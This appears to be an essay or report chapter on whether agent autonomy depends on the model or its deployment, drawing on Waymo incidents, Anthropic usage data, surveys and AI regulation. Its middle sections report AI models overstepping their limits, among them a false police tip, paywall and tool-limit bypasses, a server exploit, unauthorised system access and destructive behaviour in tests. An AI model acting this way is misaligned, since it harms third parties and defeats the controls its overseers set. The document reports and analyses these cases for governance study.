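Suppose 800 cars each make two requests an hour that need an answer, and each answer takes half a minute. About 13 assistants can keep up. If a power outage raises the rate to 12 requests an hour per car, the cars need 80 assistants, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. (The request rates are invented.) The cars and assistants work as well as before, but without more assistants the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. Waiting cars may also add to the queue by blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and warns that poor handling of requests can make delays spiral.

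Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that when its assistants are busy, it can transfer requests to another centre, call in more staff or put fewer cars on the road. Any of these steps would have shortened Waymo's queue without changing the cars' software.

So the failure depended heavily on the operation behind the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually manage the junctions. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The cars also relied on Waymo's facilities, and the company had started recalling cars at about 3 pm because those facilities had lost power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*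 (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests rather than lost connections.

The car was still part of the problem, because a more capable one would have requested fewer confirmations or moved out of the way while it waited. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably at Level 3. His test would base the level on what the car does when the control room doesn't respond, which seems a better guide for other road users than what the maker intended.

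### The freeway ban

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California in November 2026. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold vehicles back. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones in May, and earlier restrictions and fixes had not solved the problem. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that it had taken effective corrective action.

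Waymo's cars could still use surface streets, so city service continued (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the order didn't apply. It had been offering them in five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company said it would continue testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

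The order changed what the cars were allowed to do without changing the cars. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, their self-directedness fell on 11 November but their self-sufficiency stayed the same. Anyone who counts permission as part of autonomy should say the cars became less autonomous that day, which is a problem for the view that autonomy is a property of the system.

But the reason for the order supports that view. Several cars with the same software made the same kind of mistake, months apart, and none of the published explanations involves a shortage of assistants. The remedy also supports it, because a recall makes sense only if the fault is in the cars themselves. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

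### What the crash record adds

The best evidence that driverless cars can do a lot on their own is how rarely they are in crashes that injure people. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, Fortune reported in November 2026.

Remote assistants can't explain much of that difference, because they are too slow. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and the centres in the Philippines. The assistant then needs time to look and answer, so the whole exchange takes seconds. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres every second. When a child runs into the road, the car has to brake by itself, and Waymo says it doesn't design its requests for help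 as a way to avoid collisions.

The support still matters indirectly. Waymo chose the roads, mapped them and maintained the cars, so the 82 per cent figure describes its cars under those conditions and might not hold elsewhere. Counting only injury crashes also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as a car blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### What would settle it

Waymo's cars gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, by Stumpf, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 in October and notes that growing to the reported 20,000 would also require more remote staff.

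More staff wouldn't show that the cars depend on people as much as ever. If Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles a week and needed an answer every 50 miles, its assistants would give 80,000 answers. At 20 million miles and one answer every 200 miles, they would give 100,000. The company would need more assistants although each car needed only a quarter as much help per mile. The rate per mile is therefore the figure to watch, along with the kind of failure:

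| | Favours the car's own capacity | Favours dependence on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Help per mile as service spreads | Falls, and starts low in new cities | Stays level, or jumps in each new city until staff have adapted the service to it |
| When nobody answers | The car finishes the trip or parks out of the way | The car waits in traffic |
| Typical failure | Cars make the same mistake wherever they meet the same hazard | Many cars fail together when something they share breaks down |

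The freeway incursions are mostly the first kind of failure, and the power cut is mostly the second. If Waymo is right that requests per mile have fallen while the service has spread to more cities, the car's own capacity probably explains much of its success, though nobody outside the company can tell how much without the numbers.

Even a falling rate could mislead. After the power cut, Waymo built a system for marking a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars would send fewer requests about dark signals. One update from Waymo can now replace hundreds of separate answers, so the rate will fall even though the cars still rely on outside help. The rate also excludes cases where a firefighter moves a car herself. To test Waymo's claim, a regulator could ask for the number of requests people answered per thousand miles, for each city and month since launch, along with every fleet-wide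 warning and every car that somebody had to move by hand.

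## Whether the model or the deployment better predicts what agents do

Waymo does not disclose how often people help its cars, but Anthropic has published similar figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic measured how long the agent works before stopping, how often users let it act without approval, and how often they interrupt it. These figures come from ordinary use, so they can help show whether an agent's independence depends more on its model or on its deployment.

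### What each view predicts

If autonomy is a property of the model, agents should run by themselves for longer each time a company releases a better model, and change little between releases. Two people who give the same model similar work should find that it acts about as independently for both. If autonomy depends on the deployment, it should vary with the users, the permissions and the product's design even when the model stays the same. A new release would affect autonomy only through how people responded to it, for example by handing over harder work.

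This comparison is not entirely fair to the view that autonomy is a property of the system. How long people leave an agent alone mostly concerns self-directedness, where that view was already weak. Evidence about what the agent can do, or tends to do, once left alone would be a stronger test of the view.

### Claude Code in everyday use

In February 2026 Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic reported on millions of interactions with the company's agents. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. They also sampled 998,481 *tool calls* from the company's public API, the service through which other firms' software uses Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a search or editing a file. The researchers couldn't group these calls into sessions, so they had a Claude model read each call's context and estimate how complex the task was and whether a person was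 involved.

A *turn* in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted by the user. The main results were:

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | Little change |
| Turn length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions' experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
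| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Tool calls on the API with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The longest turns nearly doubled in about three months. Anthropic released new models during that time, but the growth was smooth across the releases. The researchers argue that each release should have produced a sharp jump if capability alone determined how long the agent ran.

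Experienced users both approve more automatically and interrupt more, because they tend to let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. A newcomer who approves each command individually has little reason to interrupt, since she can refuse the next one.

The agent also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the company trains the model to do this by placing it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. Such a tendency would carry over to other deployments of the same model, but the product may cause some of the stops, since Claude Code has a Plan Mode that shows users a plan before any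 work begins.

The usage study therefore calls autonomy in practice "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. The API data fit this conclusion. The researchers had Claude score each call for autonomy from 1 to 10, where a low score meant following explicit instructions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. All of these agents ran on Anthropic's models, so most of the difference presumably came from the jobs and how customers had set up the agents.

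### How much the steady growth proves

A smooth rise in running time is weaker evidence against the model's influence than it looks. A large improvement in the model could produce a gradual rise because people need time to discover what a new model can do, and they probably trust it with longer jobs only after it has managed shorter ones. The researchers also plotted a seven-day average, which would spread even a sudden jump over a week.

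The figures on experience have a similar problem. A user may well be on a newer model by her 750th session than at her tenth. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after 20. The published curve doesn't separate these explanations from a real change in habits. Comparing new and experienced users on the same model in the same week would provide much better evidence for the deployment view.

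The changes after mid-January fit that view better. The longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. The researchers suggest that newcomers changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Either explanation is more natural than a decline in the model's ability.

Turn length is also a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn were spent entirely on producing text, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without giving the user any more control. Harder tasks lengthen turns, and a later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code found that people were bringing it more complex and more valuable work.

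Claude's labels on the API calls also have limits. When it labelled a call as having no human involvement, manual checks nearly always agreed, but it sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when they didn't. The 87 and 67 per cent figures are therefore upper bounds on human involvement. The researchers also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, and all their data came from one company.

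Better models and greater trust are especially hard to separate in data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, or because it made fewer mistakes.

The researchers also infer a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. They compare METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes. They acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon doesn't measure running time. The overhang is plausible, but the gap between the figures can't show how large it is.

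### Developers who use several companies' agents

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside Anthropic's records. It reports a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most used Claude Code, but 59 per cent used GitHub Copilot's agent, half used OpenAI's Codex, and 91 per cent used at least two agents. The developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

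Testing got a 4 or 5 from 53 per cent of them and planning from 34 per cent. But the ratings for every activity ran from 1 to 5. The researchers split the variation into a part for each developer's general level, a part for each activity's average, and a remainder:

| Source of variation in reported autonomy | Share |
|---|---:|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% |
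| Everything else | 70.3% |

This is good evidence that the person matters more than the kind of programming task. It doesn't show that the person matters more than the model, because the analysis had no separate term for the model. Some of the model's influence may be in the large remainder, since 73 per cent of the developers said they match models to the difficulty of the task. The 27.6 per cent may also be too high, because some people choose higher numbers on any scale. All 11 activities were software work, and adding invoice payments or medical records would probably have increased the share for activities.

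### Changing the model in a fixed setting

A user can't safely delegate work that the model can't do, even if her permissions allow it. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a single generation of models can meaningfully change what agents can do, but how agents behave also depends on everything around the model.

Models also differ in what they tend to do. In Claude Code settings, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40 to 48 per cent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 18 to 25 per cent, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models). Because the type of setting was the same, the difference is evidence that the model helps predict what an agent does.

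These percentages don't show how often either model does damage in ordinary use, because the testers supplied the beginning of the model's response. In Anthropic's routine monitoring, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. Even so, if one model is about half as likely as another to continue a destructive course of action, someone choosing between them would want to know that before considering what permissions to grant.

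### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. It submitted sensitive forms, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

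In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

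Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Most of the other cases involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that the model obtained, without authorisation, aggregate vote counts that are normally sold for a fee. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models in September, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so the problem isn't confined to one company.

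The people running an agent are sometimes wrong about what they have set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Claude kept to the exercise it had been given and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

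### Configured and exercised autonomy

The gap between the autonomy that people configure and the autonomy that an agent exercises can arise in several ways:

| What people wanted | What was in place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless example tasks | Rules against several kinds of action, but not against forms in general | Claude sent a false tip |
| A test cut off from the outside world | A live internet connection | Claude entered real systems |
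| Payment for access to data | A fee that Claude could get round | Claude took the data without paying |
| A person checking risky actions | A request for approval | Developers often approved without looking closely |

The last row comes from Wu and colleagues. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review agents' requests for approval less closely.

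These gaps are a problem for anyone who defines autonomy as whatever the developer or user configured. On that definition, an agent that gets round a restriction has as much autonomy as one that stops and reports it, but people surely want a measure of autonomy to distinguish the two.

Even when nobody makes a mistake in configuring a deployment, the configuration doesn't determine what the agent does. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise that was deliberately connected to the internet, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. It stayed within scope in the other 34 runs of the same evaluation. Knowing the model and the settings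 is therefore not enough to predict a single run, though it may be enough to predict a rate, here about 21 per cent.

A relational theorist can answer that an arrangement is more than its settings. In Philadelphia it included a live connection, a form open to anybody, a gap in the instructions, and monitoring that took more than two months to find the tip. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) supports this view. It found that developers oversee an agent from configuration and planning through checking the results, using practices that keep changing. Developers can't settle everything beforehand, partly because a coding agent may choose commands during its task, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

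The theorist can also say that exceeding a limit is itself relational. Filling in a web form is normal for an agent, and it went wrong here because of what this form was for and what the police expected of people who used it.

That answer counts against the narrow definition of autonomy as configuration, but the model is still part of the explanation. Claude models showed persistence in both tests and internal use, which suggests that they carry the tendency from one setting to another. A person doing the same job would probably have realised that a practice message didn't belong in a murder inquiry, even without a rule about forms.

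Anthropic's response involved both the model and its surroundings. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so a model can't send another false tip from such a test, whatever its inclinations. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its own trials, and it is changing how it trains its models. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's view that training alone isn't yet sufficient.

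### Two models in two deployments

Suppose a firm tests models X and Y in two jobs to separate the effect of the model from that of the deployment. In one job, a programmer watches the agent write code and can interrupt it. In the other, the agent processes invoices over the weekend while everyone is away. The firm measures the share of tasks the agent handles correctly, and holding a doubtful invoice until Monday counts as correct.

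| Tasks that end correctly | Model X | Model Y | Gain from using Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watched coding | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Weekend invoices | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Loss from moving to invoices | 40 points | 10 points | |

The effect of the model is the average gain from using Y:

(5 + 35) / 2 = 20 points.

The effect of the deployment is the average loss from moving to invoices:

(40 + 10) / 2 = 25 points.

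The *interaction* is how much the gain from Y changes between the two jobs:

35 − 5 = 30 points.

Y helps far more with the invoices than with coding, perhaps because the programmer catches most of X's mistakes before they affect the result. The average gain of 20 points therefore overstates Y's benefit in coding and understates it for the weekend invoices.

A single ranking is enough here if the firm only wants to choose between the models, because Y is ahead in both jobs. But the firm also has to decide whether to let the agent use the firm's bank account unsupervised. The ranking doesn't show that Y gets one invoice in five wrong, which may be too many.

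Now suppose Y is more persistent than X. When a supplier's details don't match, X holds the payment until Monday, while Y finds a way to pay anyway. In coding, Y's persistence does little harm because the programmer can step in.

| Tasks that end correctly | Model X | Model Y | Gain from using Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watched coding | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Weekend invoices | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

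The ranking has reversed, so a firm that tested the models only on coding would choose Y for its invoices and get 15 more wrong in every hundred. The average effect of using Y is now −5 points, which looks small only because the gain in coding partly cancels the larger loss on invoices.

### Which one predicts better

Statisticians often answer this kind of question by working out how much of the variation in results each factor explains. For the invented figures, the standard calculation (an analysis of variance, which uses squared distances from the overall average) gives:

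| | Model | Deployment | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Y ahead in both jobs | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Ranking reversed | 3% | 83% | 13% |
| X replaced by a model that fails every task | 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The third row keeps Y's scores of 90 and 80 from the first example. A model such as GPT-2 would fail at both jobs, so almost any difference between deployments would be small compared with the gap between that model and Y.

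Whether the model or the deployment better predicts what agents do depends on which models and deployments are compared. Across models released over several years, the model probably explains most of what agents can do. Among good models available in the same month, differences in permissions, supervision and tasks could easily matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's usage figures cover a few months and one company's models, so they were always likely to make the deployment look important.

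The choice of model can also matter when the model explains little of the variation. In the reversed example the model explains only 3 per cent, yet choosing the wrong one for the invoices loses the firm 15 points. A buyer has to look at the row for the job in question.

The ranking of models can also change with the outcome being measured. A persistent model could rank first by number of tasks finished because it rarely gives up, but the order could reverse if the firm ranked the same models by how often they get around a restriction. The programmer may be happy to use the first ranking because she is there to interrupt, but the firm also needs the second before it leaves a model unattended over the weekend.

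## What rules for agents should attach to

The small firm can test two models on its own invoices before it lets one use its bank account unsupervised. A public authority can't run such tests for every firm. It could instead regulate the model and require the developer to test it before release. It could assign each agent an autonomy rating, with stricter duties at higher levels. Or it could regulate the deployment by placing duties on the people who connect an agent to a bank account and switch it on.

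The dispute over where autonomy lies doesn't settle whether rules should attach to models or to deployments. A legislature might accept that autonomy depends almost entirely on the deployment and still regulate models, because there are far fewer models than deployments to check.

### Rules for models

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's rules for models and its rules for AI systems both cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on them preliminary.

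The rules for models cover general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, such a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

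A regulator can check the amount of computing fairly easily, from records of chips and running time. It can also act before anybody has used or copied the model, which is the main attraction of this kind of rule.

The figure of 10²⁵ will go out of date, though. Suppose better methods halve the computing that a given capability requires every year (an invented rate). A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take, after n years,

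10²⁵ / 2ⁿ,

which is 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, an eighth of the threshold. Training figures also leave out whatever a better harness adds later. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model that falls below it. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, it should then consider such things as the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. The drafters evidently thought of autonomy as something a model has. But users and tools belong to deployments, so even this rule for models relies partly on facts about how people use them.

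AI companies set their own capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a "High" threshold in biology, which a model reaches if it could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats. The framework then requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release. This threshold is closer to the danger than a count of arithmetic operations. But OpenAI writes the threshold, runs the tests and can revise both, and the framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

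A model below such a threshold can still do harm. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under a less strict safety standard than its larger models of the time, and the model later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The classification was probably right, since the stricter standard was mainly about help with weapons, and filling in a web form, as the model did to send the tip, takes no unusual ability.

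### Rules for levels

The Act also includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* describes a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the Act doesn't define a scale for those levels. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) take the meaning of the phrase from the Act's preamble and require only "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Autonomy therefore helps to decide whether the Act applies, while the strictness of the rules depends mainly on the system's purpose.

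Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is generally "high-risk". The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on this classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. So a company can't avoid the stricter rules by adding an approval button or supervising the software well.

American weapons policy attaches duties to categories of autonomy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Senior officials generally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't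 need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each shot.

A developer who wants to avoid the review has a reason to describe the operator's selection of targets as broadly as possible. The Pentagon, for example, called the experimental missile off California semi-autonomous, although the missile chose which ship to target after communication had ended. The directive deals better with changes over time. It requires a new review after a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets, much as a change of tools would void one of Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates.

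Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, propose five levels of autonomy to help courts and insurers decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. At levels 1 and 2, the user supervises closely and keeps most of the liability. Responsibility starts to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they carry more of it at level 5, where the user has little control.

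However, control before the accident also matters. The small firm has little control over its agent on Saturday because it switched off approvals on Friday. If liability depended only on the agent's level of autonomy, the firm could shift its liability to the developer by changing a setting. Soder and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that users should have a duty to configure their agents with reasonable care.

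A regulator can determine an agent's intended level of autonomy from its documents, code and default settings before anybody uses it. But customers can often change the level themselves. If a firm did so on a Friday, the assigned level would be wrong by that evening.

### Rules for deployments

Some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are about how people use those systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can monitor it, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Another article requires the customer to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

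Companies don't have to comply with these rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to the small firm's agent, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

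Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause overreliance. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the customer decides whether one clerk reviews 20 decisions a day or 2,000.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy. In line with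 the dependence claim, the framework treats autonomy as depending mainly on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved.

Much of IMDA's advice is about settings an inspector could check. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A user shouldn't be able to give an agent more powers than she has herself. Where possible, software should block forbidden actions, since an agent might not follow written instructions. If the person who approves actions can't be reached, the system should refuse by default, which would stop the firm's agent from making doubtful payments over a weekend.

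One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can apply such advice. Dayos, a software company, used an agent to handle its internal requests for IT help. The company first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
|---|---:|---|
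| Password resets, requests for access | 60% | Deal with them without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| Failed connections, corrections to data links | 30% | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| Security changes, changes to live software | 10% | Nothing |

No single level would describe this agent, because its freedom changes with the request.

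An authority that regulates deployments can inspect permissions, logs and staffing, and it can act while the system is in use. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, it withdrew a permission without waiting for new software. But no authority can visit every firm that has given an agent a payment card, and a firm that expects a visit can name a supervisor who doesn't have time for the job. Inspection findings also become outdated quickly, because a supplier can update the model without the firm noticing.

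Companies that host agents for many customers could help, because they can see at least some of the settings. A law could require them to keep logs and to warn a customer who turns on unattended payments. They would then know a good deal about their customers' business, so the law would also have to limit how they use that information.

### Whether a person should approve every action

The simplest rule for a deployment would require a person to approve everything the agent does. Anthropic argued against such a rule in its February 2026 study of agents in use, saying it would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company preferred rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and step in.

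Anthropic sells agents, and customers will pay more for one that interrupts them less. Its study also measured users' habits, not safety, and didn't compare how much harm gets through when people approve each action with how much gets through when they step in only if needed. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the result before they release it. Checking a medical or legal document may take as much expertise as writing it.

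Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from the opposite concern, that risks to people increase as users give up control. They reviewed research and product descriptions and sorted the likely benefits and risks of agents under 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. Their conclusion is a reasoned forecast, since they didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. The four authors work at Hugging Face, which publishes software for building agents, so they have a commercial connection too, though their conclusion does little to help sell agents.

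The two positions are closer than they sound. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. They accept "semi-autonomous" agents that leave people some control, and they don't ask for approval of every action. Anthropic could accept much of this position. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to rule out a type of agent in advance.

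It's hard to say which agents a ban would cover. Mitchell and colleagues' scale puts an agent at the top level if its model creates and executes new code. The tester's sealed agent does that, but it can't affect anything outside its machine. The firm's agent may never write code, which would put it lower on the scale, but it can send money to a thief. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to a bank account could empty it, but a ban on the top level wouldn't prevent this.

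The main problem with requiring approval for every action is rubber-stamping. If an agent takes 600 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, someone must spend 100 minutes approving them. Anthropic says that users sometimes tune out repeated requests, and Wu and colleagues' survey of developers supports this. A narrower rule could require approval only for irreversible actions. In its study, Anthropic estimated that these make up 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions, or about five in 600. The share would be higher for an agent that pays bills, but a person could still consider each payment.

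IMDA recommends something similar, including approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It also advises organisations to watch for reviewers who answer very quickly or rarely refuse. But a low refusal rate is hard to interpret. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses 0.1 per cent and a careless one refuses none, so it would take thousands of decisions to tell them apart. Planting wrong proposals, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends, would reveal the difference much sooner.

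Speed is more of a problem for Anthropic's alternative. Stepping in works only if

time to notice + time to respond < time until the harm is permanent.

A programmer has time to stop a bad edit and can usually undo it. A bank transfer may be final within seconds. The owner who looks at her phone on Saturday evening is monitoring the agent in some sense, but too late to stop the payment. Somebody has to approve a fast, irreversible action beforehand, or the system has to delay it. If the bank held every payment to a new account until Monday afternoon, the owner could monitor her agent effectively without approving anything in advance.

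Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the ability to say "no", but that ability does little good unless they have time to use it. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People had time to compare separate warning systems, which gave them some independent evidence, and they discovered the error. Someone who approves an agent's actions from the agent's own summary has no such evidence, even if she reads every word.

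### The moral crumple zone

A rule that puts a person in charge of an agent also makes it easy to blame that person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how people can wrongly blame a human operator for the behaviour of a system that the operator had limited control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

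On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Whenever the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier movements. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the test system was driving.

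Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

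Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. Her job was to watch the road, she could have braked at any time, and 5.6 seconds is long enough for an attentive driver to react. But Uber relied solely on one person, alone on a monotonous drive, to catch its software's mistakes. Research on automation gave the company good reason to expect that such a person would stop paying attention. Vasquez seems to deserve blame for looking at the phone, but it also seems unfair that she was the only one to face a criminal charge.

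### The user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle such questions before an accident. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The legal definition of autonomy therefore refers to what people are doing as well as to the machine.

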